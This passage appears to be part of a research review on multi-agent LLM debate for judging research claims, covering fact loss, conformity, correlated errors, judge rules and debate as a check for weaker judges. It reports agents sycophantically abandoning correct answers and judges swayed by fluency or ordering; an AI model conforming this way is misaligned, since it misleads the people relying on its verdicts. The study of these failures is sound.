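Research claims can have the same structure. Suppose one agent has a paper showing that debate helps only when the first answers disagree, and another has a paper showing that copies of the strongest models rarely disagree at first. Each agent would rate the sub-claim "The gain holds for the strongest current models" as unknown, but the two papers together are evidence against it. Agents that share only a status and a confidence would miss this, which is a good reason to exchange the passages as well.

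Chu and Shen also tested whether it helps for the agent that needs information to ask for it first. One agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and the other needed a particular entry. They could send at most 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The pair was right in all 100 cases when the second agent began by naming the entry, but in only 74 when the first agent had to choose what to send without knowing which entry was needed. A verifier should therefore ask the builder for something specific, such as a comparison with majority voting, not just for "more evidence". Asking first no longer helped when a compact code let the whole table fit within the limit.

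Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly about a table of 1,024 entries, even though it received all of them. It answered all 25 correctly when it was allowed more reasoning.

These were artificial tasks with one right answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied discussions of news stories and moral dilemmas. They broke each case into short facts, marked the ones that could change a reader's judgement, and divided the facts among agents with different starting positions. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read each other's answers. Discussion caused much of this loss. On news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds without contact with each other and 67.8% when they had contact. The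 agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific details. In a research assessment, those details would include sample sizes, the models tested and the conditions on a finding.

The measure counts the facts agents repeat in their latest answers, so a missing fact may still be in the transcript for a judge to read. But the losses can affect the outcome. The group reached the wrong judgement 19.2% of the time on moral cases that a single model judged correctly when given all the facts.

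Changing the agents' personalities did little to preserve facts. A "stubborn" prompt kept their positions apart but preserved little more of the evidence. A group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss, but their figures suggest that the mixed group did better because Gemini and Qwen retain more facts than GPT-4.1 does. In groups that ran on a single model, GPT-4.1 retained 32%, Gemini 65% and Qwen 72%. The average of these is 56%, close to the mixed group's result.

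Pitre and colleagues studied how agents use evidence and found reasoning errors in 35% of the debates that ended right and 35% of those that ended wrong. A wrong framing of the question persisted through the discussion in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Some of this gap is true by definition, because a debate that ends wrong has failed to correct itself. The order of events is more informative. Agents that agreed too early went on to ignore a result from one of their tools 2.8 times as often as agents at the same stage of other debates. New evidence is therefore most useful before the agents have settled on an answer.

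Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared ledger of evidence outside the conversation, though they did not test one. The builder's record could serve this purpose if the agents received it again in every round and the judge read it alongside their closing arguments, but it would have to be accurate. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false version of a news story, 58.9% of the group's final answers repeated some of the misinformation, even though the other agents had true facts about it. GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when it could compare them with the original article. This is another reason to run the existence and support checks before the debate, while the sources are still at hand.

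## Agreement without evidence: sycophancy and shared errors

A panel can reach agreement in two bad ways that look alike from outside. Suppose the builder cites the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues for the sub-claim that exchanging answers causes the gain in accuracy. The verifier objects that the paper's factual tests include no comparison with majority voting. The builder repeats its case, and the verifier withdraws the objection without having read anything new. This is *sycophantic agreement*, in which an agent gives up its position because others hold a different one. In another run, the verifier never notices the missing comparison, because it runs on the same model as the builder and overlooks the same things. The two agents agree from the start because they have *correlated errors*.

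The judge receives a unanimous "supported" whether the verifier dropped its objection to agree with the builder or shared the builder's error and never objected. Making the verifier more stubborn can help with the first problem but not the second. A system can tell the two apart only if it records each agent's answer before the agents read one another's answers.

### When an agent gives up the right answer

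Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define the *disagreement collapse rate* for questions on which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right. The rate is the share of these questions that do not end with every agent right.

Suppose two agents answer 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 15, and only one is right on the other 25. After the debate, 10 of those 25 end with both agents right, 9 with both giving the same wrong answer, 1 with two different wrong answers, and 5 with the agents still split. The collapse rate counts the last three groups, so it is (9 + 1 + 5) / 25 = 60%. The name is a little misleading, since the agents still disagree in 5 of the 15 "collapsed" debates and one of them may still have the right answer. The rate also ignores the 60 questions that both agents first got right, even if they later talk each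 other out of some of those answers.

The collapse rate on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, was 81.7% for two copies of Qwen3-32B and 86.4% for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen pair answered 83.6% of all the questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for one copy. With three copies of Qwen the collapse rate fell to 43.4%, but the comparison is biased in favor of the larger group, because a disagreement among three agents can begin with two of them already right.

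Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent merely echoed the others. Agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). This is partly expected, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others.

Yao and colleagues tested whether temperament matters by writing eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony above accuracy. The worst pairings generally had two very compliant agents. They recommend mixing the two temperaments, because a debate also needs someone who will accept a good argument.

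But the gains from mixing were small. Across 45 pairings of Qwen with itself on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and even the best pairing did worse than one copy working alone. When Qwen debated Llama, the best pairing was two troublemakers, which does not fit the recommendation. Prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style test, where the best and worst Qwen–Llama pairings were 5.9 points apart. Since Yao and colleagues picked the best pairings after seeing the results, new questions would probably show smaller gains.

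### Debate compared with revising alone

An agent may improve its answer in a debate simply because it gets a second look at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated this effect from that of reading other agents. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and reasoning of the other nine before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to control for the longer input. Each team then voted.

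The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult exam questions.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
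| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate beat a single answer in four of the six rows, so it would have looked successful if a single answer had been the only baseline. Revising alone beat debate in all six, although the two differences for Llama could be chance. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% when its copies revised alone and 60.7% when they debated. Yet the debating copies agreed more, with an average of 90.1% giving the team's most common answer, compared with 81.7% of the copies that worked alone. A judge that treated agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have chosen the less accurate team.

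In the Qwen debates on MMLU-Hard, agents changed their answers in both directions. 12.9% of agents with a right answer abandoned it, and 18.9% of agents with a wrong answer corrected it. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as a net benefit to individual agents, but the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 agents are right, 12.9% of them is about eight agents lost, and 18.9% of the other 40 is about eight gained. The gains and losses therefore roughly cancelled out, while revising alone moved more teams to the right answer.

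Ministral lost 70% of its right answers on GSM-Hard after exposure to other agents, which looks like an extreme case of giving way. Some of these losses may have been technical failures. The agents had only 350 tokens for each GSM-Hard answer, and the same limit had ruined 82% of Ministral's answers in a pilot on MMLU-Hard before Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it for that benchmark.

These are small models, and the agents had no roles, tools or sources. The margins of error on MMLU-Hard, about 5.5 points either way, were also calculated as though three runs on the same 100 questions were 300 different questions. A preliminary run with Qwen2.5-32B showed more conformity than the small models, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test reasoning models.

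As a remedy, Ji hid the agents' identities in the panel of three GPT-5.5 agents, but this changed accuracy by at most one or two points on three benchmarks. This is probably because an anonymous agent can still count how many others disagree with it. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that their agents mostly followed the majority but also favoured whichever answer came first in the list. The agents conformed nearly as much when they read two other agents as when they read nine. Bertalanič and Fortuna had sorted the list by stated confidence, so shuffling it might help more than removing names, but they left that for later work.

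### Changed wording and changed positions

Newer models may have the opposite problem. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some panels used only GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. At each turn, an agent replied to a message, labelled how far it agreed with it, and recorded its current answer to the survey question.

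The prompt's tone greatly affected how much agreement agents reported. When the prompt asked for common ground, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the panel. When it told them to stress-test each position, they reported it in 10% to 19%. A separate model that read only the text mostly confirmed these labels, so the agents did write more critically. But when an agent's first and last answers were compared, it had chosen the same survey option in 92% to 97% of cases.

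Qian then secretly instructed one agent to oppose whatever the other had just argued. The other agent reported leaning towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%, but changed its answer only 7.7% of the time, up from 6.4%. Adding an agent that always disagrees may therefore increase conflict in a debate without changing the verdict.

Agents rarely changed their answers, and when they did, it was mostly after an explicit concession. When an agent disagreed with its partner and the partner reported strong agreement with the criticism, the partner switched every time in the all-GPT pairs and 55% of the time in the mixed pairs, though each figure is based on 16 to 20 cases. In one example, an agent switched after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had left out of its own reasoning.

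Survey opinions have no right answer, so the study cannot show whether the agents were too stubborn. Many of the agents probably also started with the same opinion, which would leave little to change. Still, the study gives a judge good reason to compare the agents' recorded answers before and after a debate instead of inferring a change of mind from the tone of their replies.

### Three agents with the same mistakes

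Ji's panel of a Skeptic, an Advocate and a Domain expert is closer to research assessment because it checks claims against evidence, and all three agents read the same evidence. Ji compared the panel with a single agent on six benchmarks. The panel's accuracy was 8.5 points higher on VitaminC, which tests claims against subtly edited Wikipedia passages, but 4.4 points lower on SciFact, the only one of the six that tests scientific claims. The panel had a small but reliable gain on one other benchmark, and the differences on the remaining three could be due to chance.

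None of these figures isolates the effect of debate, because the single agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini. Ji states this limitation plainly, and a further test shows how much it matters. On three benchmarks, Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model:

| Benchmark | Panel accuracy | GPT-5 mini accuracy | Panel's lead over GPT-5 mini | Reasoning model accuracy | Reported lead over reasoning model |
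|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 85.3 | 76.8 | +8.5 | 90.9 | −1.3 |
| RAGTruth | 65.8 | 63.8 | +2.0 | 62.4 | −2.3 |
| WiCE | 80.9 | 82.8 | −2.0 | 73.4 | −2.3 |

Two of the three signs reverse, and the panel loses its lead on VitaminC. The last column does not match the panel accuracies in the table, which would give −5.6, +3.4 and +7.5, so Ji may have used a different set of panel runs for it. Both results hold with either set of figures.

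Comparisons within the panel avoid this problem. Ji measured the embedding distance between each second-round argument and everything in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means identical texts, so the typical argument added little. Embeddings can miss a short but decisive objection, however, as they do with negation. Ji concludes that the second round mainly *recalibrates* the panel, meaning that the agents become more or less willing to accept claims but learn nothing new.

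Panels also leaned towards rejecting claims when the Skeptic spoke first and towards accepting them when the Advocate did. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the speaking order, and the best order nearly matched GPT-5 mini's 81.3%. On the other benchmarks, accuracy varied by four points or less. A system could run the debate in several orders and treat a claim as unsettled if the verdict changes.

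Ji also used an automatic search to rewrite the agents' prompts. On 120 new items, the best of seven rewrites raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, a gain that is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of rewrites. It fixed seven answers, all on items where the original panel had declined to decide. The panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong under the original prompts and under every rewrite. In 40 of those, the evidence supported the claim but the panel rejected it. Combining the seven rewrites would not have helped, because the best one solved every item that any of them solved.

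One result favours the exchange. On WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia claims with their sources, agents reached 83.6% when they could read the previous round and 78.8% when Ji hid it. Discussion can apparently help an agent notice details it missed in evidence it already had.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

If the agents make the same mistakes, three votes carry less information than three independent votes would. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fail on the same items. The average of *n* equally correlated votes has the same variance as the average of

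*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling online shopping data, applies this formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts that act as judges. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 votes were worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.8.

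Ji reports correlations of 0.52 between the Skeptic and the Advocate, 0.65 between the Skeptic and the Domain expert, and 0.86 between the Advocate and the Domain expert. At the average correlation of 0.67, the formula makes the three votes worth about 1.3 independent votes. The Skeptic was more independent on the harder tests, where its correlation with the Advocate fell to 0.38 on SciFact and 0.29 on WiCE. Ji does not give separate correlations for the first round, so some of the correlation may come from the agents reading one another's responses.

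Shared errors also make it more harmful for an agent to give way to the majority. If nine other agents disagree with it and they worked independently, it has good reason to reconsider. But if the nine are copies of one model, they may count as only one or two independent opinions, and the agent will give them far too much weight.

Using different models only partly reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine votes from a panel spanning seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes on natural language inference, the task that underlies many support checks. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised accuracy by less than a point, and a Qwen–Llama pair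 did slightly worse than two copies of Qwen. Qian's mixed panels disagreed more in their replies than the all-GPT panels did, but they changed their answers about as rarely. Different companies train their models on much the same text, which may explain why the models share so many errors.

### Why exchanging answers may not favour the truth

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that debate by itself should not make agents more accurate. In the paper's model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. An answer's share of the total is both the agent's belief in that answer and the probability that the agent gives it. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself.

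Suppose five agents each have a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, and each agent's belief will then be (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, it rises to 73%, and if only one is, it falls to 47%, but these movements balance out. More generally, an agent with belief *p* and total count *A* that reads *n* answers can expect a new belief of

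(*pA* + *pn*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The argument holds only if agents update solely by counting answers and the average belief of the agents each one reads equals its own belief.

Voting still helps in this model. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and work independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they hold one round of debate and answer again, that falls to 67.5%, because their errors are correlated after they have all reacted to the same answers.

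In experiments with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Choi and colleagues found that voting averaged 76.9% over seven tests and the best form of debate 73.8%. Nearly all of this lead comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, voting averaged higher on those six tests, 69.7% to 67.4%. This is strong evidence that voting matches debate for these models, but the evidence that voting is better depends on the model and the task.

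The assumption that agents only count answers no longer holds when they share new evidence. Suppose one agent has found a passage that settles the question and is 90% sure of the right answer, while two others are at 50%. If each has a total count of 10 and they exchange only answers, the informed agent's confidence in the right answer falls to 84% on average and the others' rises to 53%. The group's average stays at 63%. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for groups whose members start with different beliefs. If the informed agent shares the passage instead, the others have a reason to move towards the right answer that does not depend on how many agents already hold it. Giving agents separate sources, as Tool-MAD does, should therefore help most when they also exchange what they find. Ji and Qian both recommend separate evidence, though neither tested it.

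Choi and colleagues also tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers. When they used an answer key to do this, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but no real system has such a key. When they used the majority's answer instead, accuracy after five rounds reached at most 75.8%, still below that of a simple vote. In research assessment, verified passages might partly replace the answer key. If a checked passage supports the verifier's objection, the system could keep that objection open until the builder produces a passage that answers it, whatever the other agents think.

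### What confidence scores reveal

Another way to tilt the process is to give more weight to confident agents. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that when agents weight answers by confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round, provided that more confident answers are more often right. The proof keeps the counting model, so the agents need no new evidence.

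Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give better confidence scores and to use the scores of others. To start each debate with more varied answers, they sampled ten and kept the five with the most distinct options. On GPQA, graduate-level science questions that they did not use in training, Qwen reached 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a majority vote and 33.9% for ordinary debate. On the full MMLU exam, the gain over voting was only half a point.

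Selecting for variety alone was less reliable. It raised the share of questions on which at least one of Qwen's five starting answers was right from 79% to 91%, but accuracy on the full MMLU exam was 74.3%, compared with 76.4% for a vote. A debate can discard a right answer it started with, and selecting for variety also favors unusual wrong answers.

Confidence scores are much less informative without special training. In the MMLU-Hard debates of Bertalanič and Fortuna, the Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 95% but were right 60% of the time. In debate, agents with right answers were only 1.4 points more confident than agents with wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points when they revised alone. Reading unrelated reasoning narrowed the gap to 0.7 points, so the narrowing may come from reading any other text rather than from social pressure.

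GPT-5.5 did not do much better in Ji's panel. Second-round answers with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 63% of the time, compared with about 58% for those above 0.9. An agent's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether it was right. A judge that weighted these agents by confidence would mostly favor those that consistently state high confidence.

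A model's confidence can also be estimated from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes. Keramati and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on essay scoring, where the Constructor argues for a score and the Auditor criticises the argument. GPT-5-mini flagged responses with severe failures, such as invented evidence or contradictions. When a random flagged response was compared with a random unflagged one, the probabilities ranked the flagged response as less trustworthy 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor, where chance is 50%.

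If the same holds for research claims, low word probabilities could help a system decide which of the builder's arguments to recheck, but they would be a poor guide to which of the verifier's objections to trust. Keramati and colleagues suggest that criticism is harder to predict because there are many possible things to criticise, so a sound objection can have low word probabilities. The experiment tested one small model on one task and compared its confidence with another model's ratings of its reasoning. It did not test whether confidence tracks the accuracy of the final score.

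## The judge: from arguments to accept, revise or reject

After the debate, the judge has the sub-claims, the check results, the objections and replies, and often a vote from each agent. It must turn these into one verdict. Published systems do this in four main ways, and the same debate can lead to different verdicts depending on the method.

Suppose the builder claims that exchanging answers causes a gain in accuracy. The verifier objects that the cited study did not compare debate with majority voting. The builder replies that debate beat a single answer, and a third agent sides with the builder. A majority vote would accept the claim by two to one and discard the objection. Fixed rules can protect a minority, for instance by blocking acceptance until someone has answered every objection. A model that reads the whole transcript, like VerifyAgent's Arbitrator, may detect that the builder's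 reply does not address the objection, but it may also accept the reply because it is fluent. A model that rules on each challenge and rebuttal separately only decides whether that reply answers that objection. The system then needs another rule to turn the rulings into a verdict.

### Six rules and a weak veto

Ji's panel combines its votes with a short program instead of a judge model. The Skeptic, the Advocate and the Domain expert each vote that the evidence supports the claim, vote that it does not, or abstain. The program goes through six rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

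1. If the structure of the input already settles the case, return an early verdict.
2. If at least two agents vote "supported", accept.
3. If at least two agents vote "not supported", reject.
4. If nobody could judge the input, return "unjudgeable".
5. If the vote is split and the Skeptic uses its veto, reject.
6. Otherwise, abstain.

Only the Skeptic has a veto, but it is the fifth rule the program checks. If the Advocate and the Domain expert both vote "supported", rule 2 accepts the claim before the program reaches the veto. When all three agents vote "supported" or "not supported", two of them must agree, so the veto can matter only if an agent abstains. It would decide a case where the Advocate votes "supported", the Skeptic votes "not supported" and the Domain expert abstains.

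This order gives most of the power to the two most similar agents. On SciFact and WiCE, where the Skeptic's errors differed most from the Advocate's, the errors of the Advocate and the Domain expert had correlations of 0.89 and 0.93. Those two agents therefore tend to form a majority, right or wrong, on the benchmarks where the Skeptic could contribute most.

Moving the veto to the top of the list could only lower the panel's acceptance rate for supported claims, which was already just 63% in SciFact. Ji suggests weighting each role by its measured reliability and training a rule for when to abstain, but tested neither. With Ji's best rewritten prompt, the Skeptic was supposed to accept valid paraphrases and, when support was missing, vote "not supported" instead of abstaining. Ji also scores every abstention as an error, which makes sense for a benchmark with two possible answers, but in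 research assessment an abstention can become *revise*.

### Ruling on each objection

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system for questions where a better argument could overturn any position. Each agent keeps a record of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each item a strength from 0 to 1. The agents challenge items in one another's records, and the challenged agent refutes the challenge, concedes or defers. A separate model, the adjudicator, then rules on the exchange. It has no position of its own and is not told which worldview each agent argues from.

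The adjudicator scores both sides for logic and for ethics, and the program combines the two scores using weights that the user sets. A threshold τ then determines the ruling:

- *critique valid* if the challenge leads by at least τ
- *rebuttal valid* if the rebuttal leads by at least τ
- *unresolved* if neither side leads by that much

Suppose all the weight is on logic and τ is 0.2. If the objection about majority voting scores 0.8 and the builder's reply scores 0.4, the critique is valid. If the builder finds a second study that includes the missing comparison, its reply might score 0.7, and the exchange would be unresolved.

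Each ruling requires a change to the record. After a valid critique, the defender must weaken at least one item. After an unresolved exchange, it must add a note about the uncertainty. After a valid rebuttal, the item it defended becomes stronger. The defender can't strengthen an existing item on its own initiative. This would suit research assessment well, because two friendly agents could not remove a sound objection by outvoting it.

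The outcome depends on the adjudicator's standards. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates per adjudicator setting on whether free will exists, between an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored logic alone or balanced logic with ethics, but the Supernaturalist did better with similar arguments when the adjudicator scored ethics alone. The question has no known correct answer, so the experiment can't show which setting produced better judgments.

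A judge of research claims has little reason to score ethics, but it needs comparable settings, such as whether an observational study can justify a causal word like "makes" and how many studies are enough. If the designer doesn't specify these, the judge will still apply some standard, but nobody will know which one.

### A tournament of arguments

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, have a model write arguments for and against a claim. A judge model then compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. The program scores the arguments with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each argument a strength θ, chosen so that argument *a* beats argument *b* with probability

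θ*ₐ* / (θ*ₐ* + θ*_b*).

ART averages this strength with a rating the judge gave the argument in isolation. It then adjusts the claim's starting rating, *c*. With one supporting argument of strength *s* and one attacking argument of strength *t*, the final score is *c* + (*s* − *t*)(1 − *c*) if the support is stronger, and *c* − (*t* − *s*)*c* if the attack is stronger. ART labels the claim true if the final score is above 0.5.

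Suppose the claim and both arguments start at 0.5, and the judge prefers the supporting argument in the only match. The winner's strength is 1 and the loser's is 0, so averaging each with its starting rating gives 0.75 and 0.25. The claim's score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and ART labels it true. Without the match, the two arguments would cancel out, leaving the claim at exactly 0.5, and ART would label it false.

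The main experiments used one argument on each side, so the "tournament" was a single match. With two arguments on each side, which makes four matches, accuracy rose in nine of 15 comparisons and fell in six.

ART makes a verdict easy to trace, and a user who disagrees can point to the comparison that went wrong. But it did not make the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, more accurate. When Wadhwa and colleagues simply asked that model whether each claim was true, it was right about 76.0% of medical claims, 81.0% of claims from StrategyQA (a test of multi-step reasoning) and 81.6% of claims from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions). None of the main ART configurations that used it as the judge did as well. The researchers suggest that extra branches of argument can add noise for larger models. The models also wrote their arguments without searching for evidence, so the judge compared how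 persuasive they were. In a research assessment, the judge could compare the cited passages instead.

### From sub-claims to one verdict

A research claim usually asserts several things, and it is fully supported only if all of them are. In the invented record of five sub-claims about debate, one is supported, one is contested, two are unknown and one is refuted, so the judge can't accept the claim as worded. It doesn't have to reject the claim either, because the builder can narrow or drop the weak parts. A workable rule would be for the judge to accept a claim when every sub-claim is supported, and to reject it when the evidence refutes the sub-claim that all the others depend on, or when a thorough search finds no evidence for that sub-claim. Otherwise the judge would return *revise*.

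The judge accepts a claim only if it finds every sub-claim supported, so small error rates compound. If a claim has ten sub-claims, all supported, and the judge is right about each with probability 0.95, independently, it will accept the claim about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To accept 90% of such claims, it would have to be right about each sub-claim about 99% of the time.

The strict rule wrongly accepts claims much less often than it wrongly rejects them. If exactly one of the ten sub-claims is unsupported, the judge accepts the whole claim only if it misses that one and gets the other nine right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. Good claims are more likely to be rejected the longer they are. Wrong rejections are less common when the judge's errors are correlated, because if its mistakes cluster on the same few claims, it will get every sub-claim right in more than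 60% of the rest.

Ji tested a version of this by joining claims from WiCE in groups of four. The panel was supposed to accept a group only if the evidence supported all four claims. It accepted 3.8% of the fully supported groups. The single agent, which ran on a different model, accepted 0.2%. Overall accuracy was close to 50% for both, because rejection was correct for half the groups and both systems rejected almost everything.

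This result is worse than accumulated small errors can explain. On single WiCE claims, the panel accepted 79.5% of the supported ones. If it had judged the four parts separately and independently at that rate, it would have accepted 0.795⁴, or about 40%, of the supported groups. Something about the joined claim must have caused most of the failures. The agents may have had trouble matching four statements to a longer body of evidence, or they may have rejected claims whenever one part was hard to find, because they were instructed to look for incomplete support. Either way, the result is a good reason for a judge to rule on sub-claims one at a time and for a program to combine the rulings.

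An alternative is averaging, which CHAL uses to calculate the strength of an agent's thesis. By default, CHAL takes the average strength of the *n* claims behind the thesis and multiplies it by *n* / (*n* + 1), which favors theses with more claims. Ten claims of strength 0.9 give 0.82. If new evidence cuts one of them to 0.1, the thesis only falls to 0.75, although a research claim that needed all ten would now be in serious doubt. Because of the multiplier, six claims of strength 0.6 also score higher (0.51) than one certain claim (0.50).

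CHAL has a better rule for claims lower down in the record. No claim there may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. A judge could apply the same limit to the final verdict when a claim needs all of its parts to be true.

### When debate helps a weaker judge

All these methods rely on the judge to tell a good objection from a bad one. This is harder when the debaters are more capable than the judge, the situation debate was originally meant to handle. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate in this situation on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, because a program can check the answers to both.

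In each test, a stronger model proposed an answer and a weaker model judged whether that answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, only the proposer defended its answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model also examined the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view.

The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some of its own checking.

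| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

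Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. The explanation is plausible, but both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough without the other.

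Two programming cases show the difference. In one, the proposer's program had to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the sum for *n* nodes is at least 2*n* − 1, so three nodes cannot have a sum of 3, though the program would allow that request. The judge worked out the bound itself, traced the example and rejected the program. It had accepted the same program when there was no critic.

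In the other case, gpt-oss-20B, as judge, received an equally good objection, that the program failed when *n* = 0. It had the code but did not check the objection against it. It replied incorrectly that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the answer with high confidence.

The gain depends partly on the method debate replaced, consultancy, in which one-sided advocacy can make a judge too ready to agree. When a simpler judge prompt improved the consultancy results, the Qwen gain shrank but remained significant. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's first message.

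Code and puzzles are unusually easy to check, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result carries over to research. The closest equivalent in research assessment would be an objection that the judge can check against a source, such as "the paper's factual tests include no majority vote". The judge needs the paper to do this, because a judge with only the transcript has to rely on what the debaters say about it.

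### Judging which research is worth doing

Some research judgements can't be checked by looking up an answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Chance is 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way. The other frontier models scored as low as 41%, and none did reliably better than guessing.

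The labels are researchers' opinions, and Baig and colleagues had difficulty finding agreement among them. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, so discussion between human experts evidently did not produce agreement by itself either. Among researchers who reported strong confidence, agreement after discussion was 68%. The benchmark keeps only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, so it contains the easiest cases.

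A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. The first point is correct, since the schedule allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might raise both scores.

*TASTE* tests whether models can pick the more promising project. That is a more subjective judgment than whether a passage supports a claim, so a model that fails the test could still judge evidence soundly. Models also do better when experiments supply feedback. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed successive experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental computing (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A debate judge gets no such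 feedback because it never learns whether its last verdict was right.

### Order, length and familiar style

A judge model can also respond to features of the debate unrelated to the evidence. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Even after they averaged the results over both orders, the models most sensitive to order tended to do worse. Averaging cancels the effect of order but doesn't give the model better grounds for choosing. A system should treat a claim as unsettled if the verdict depends on which side the judge reads first.

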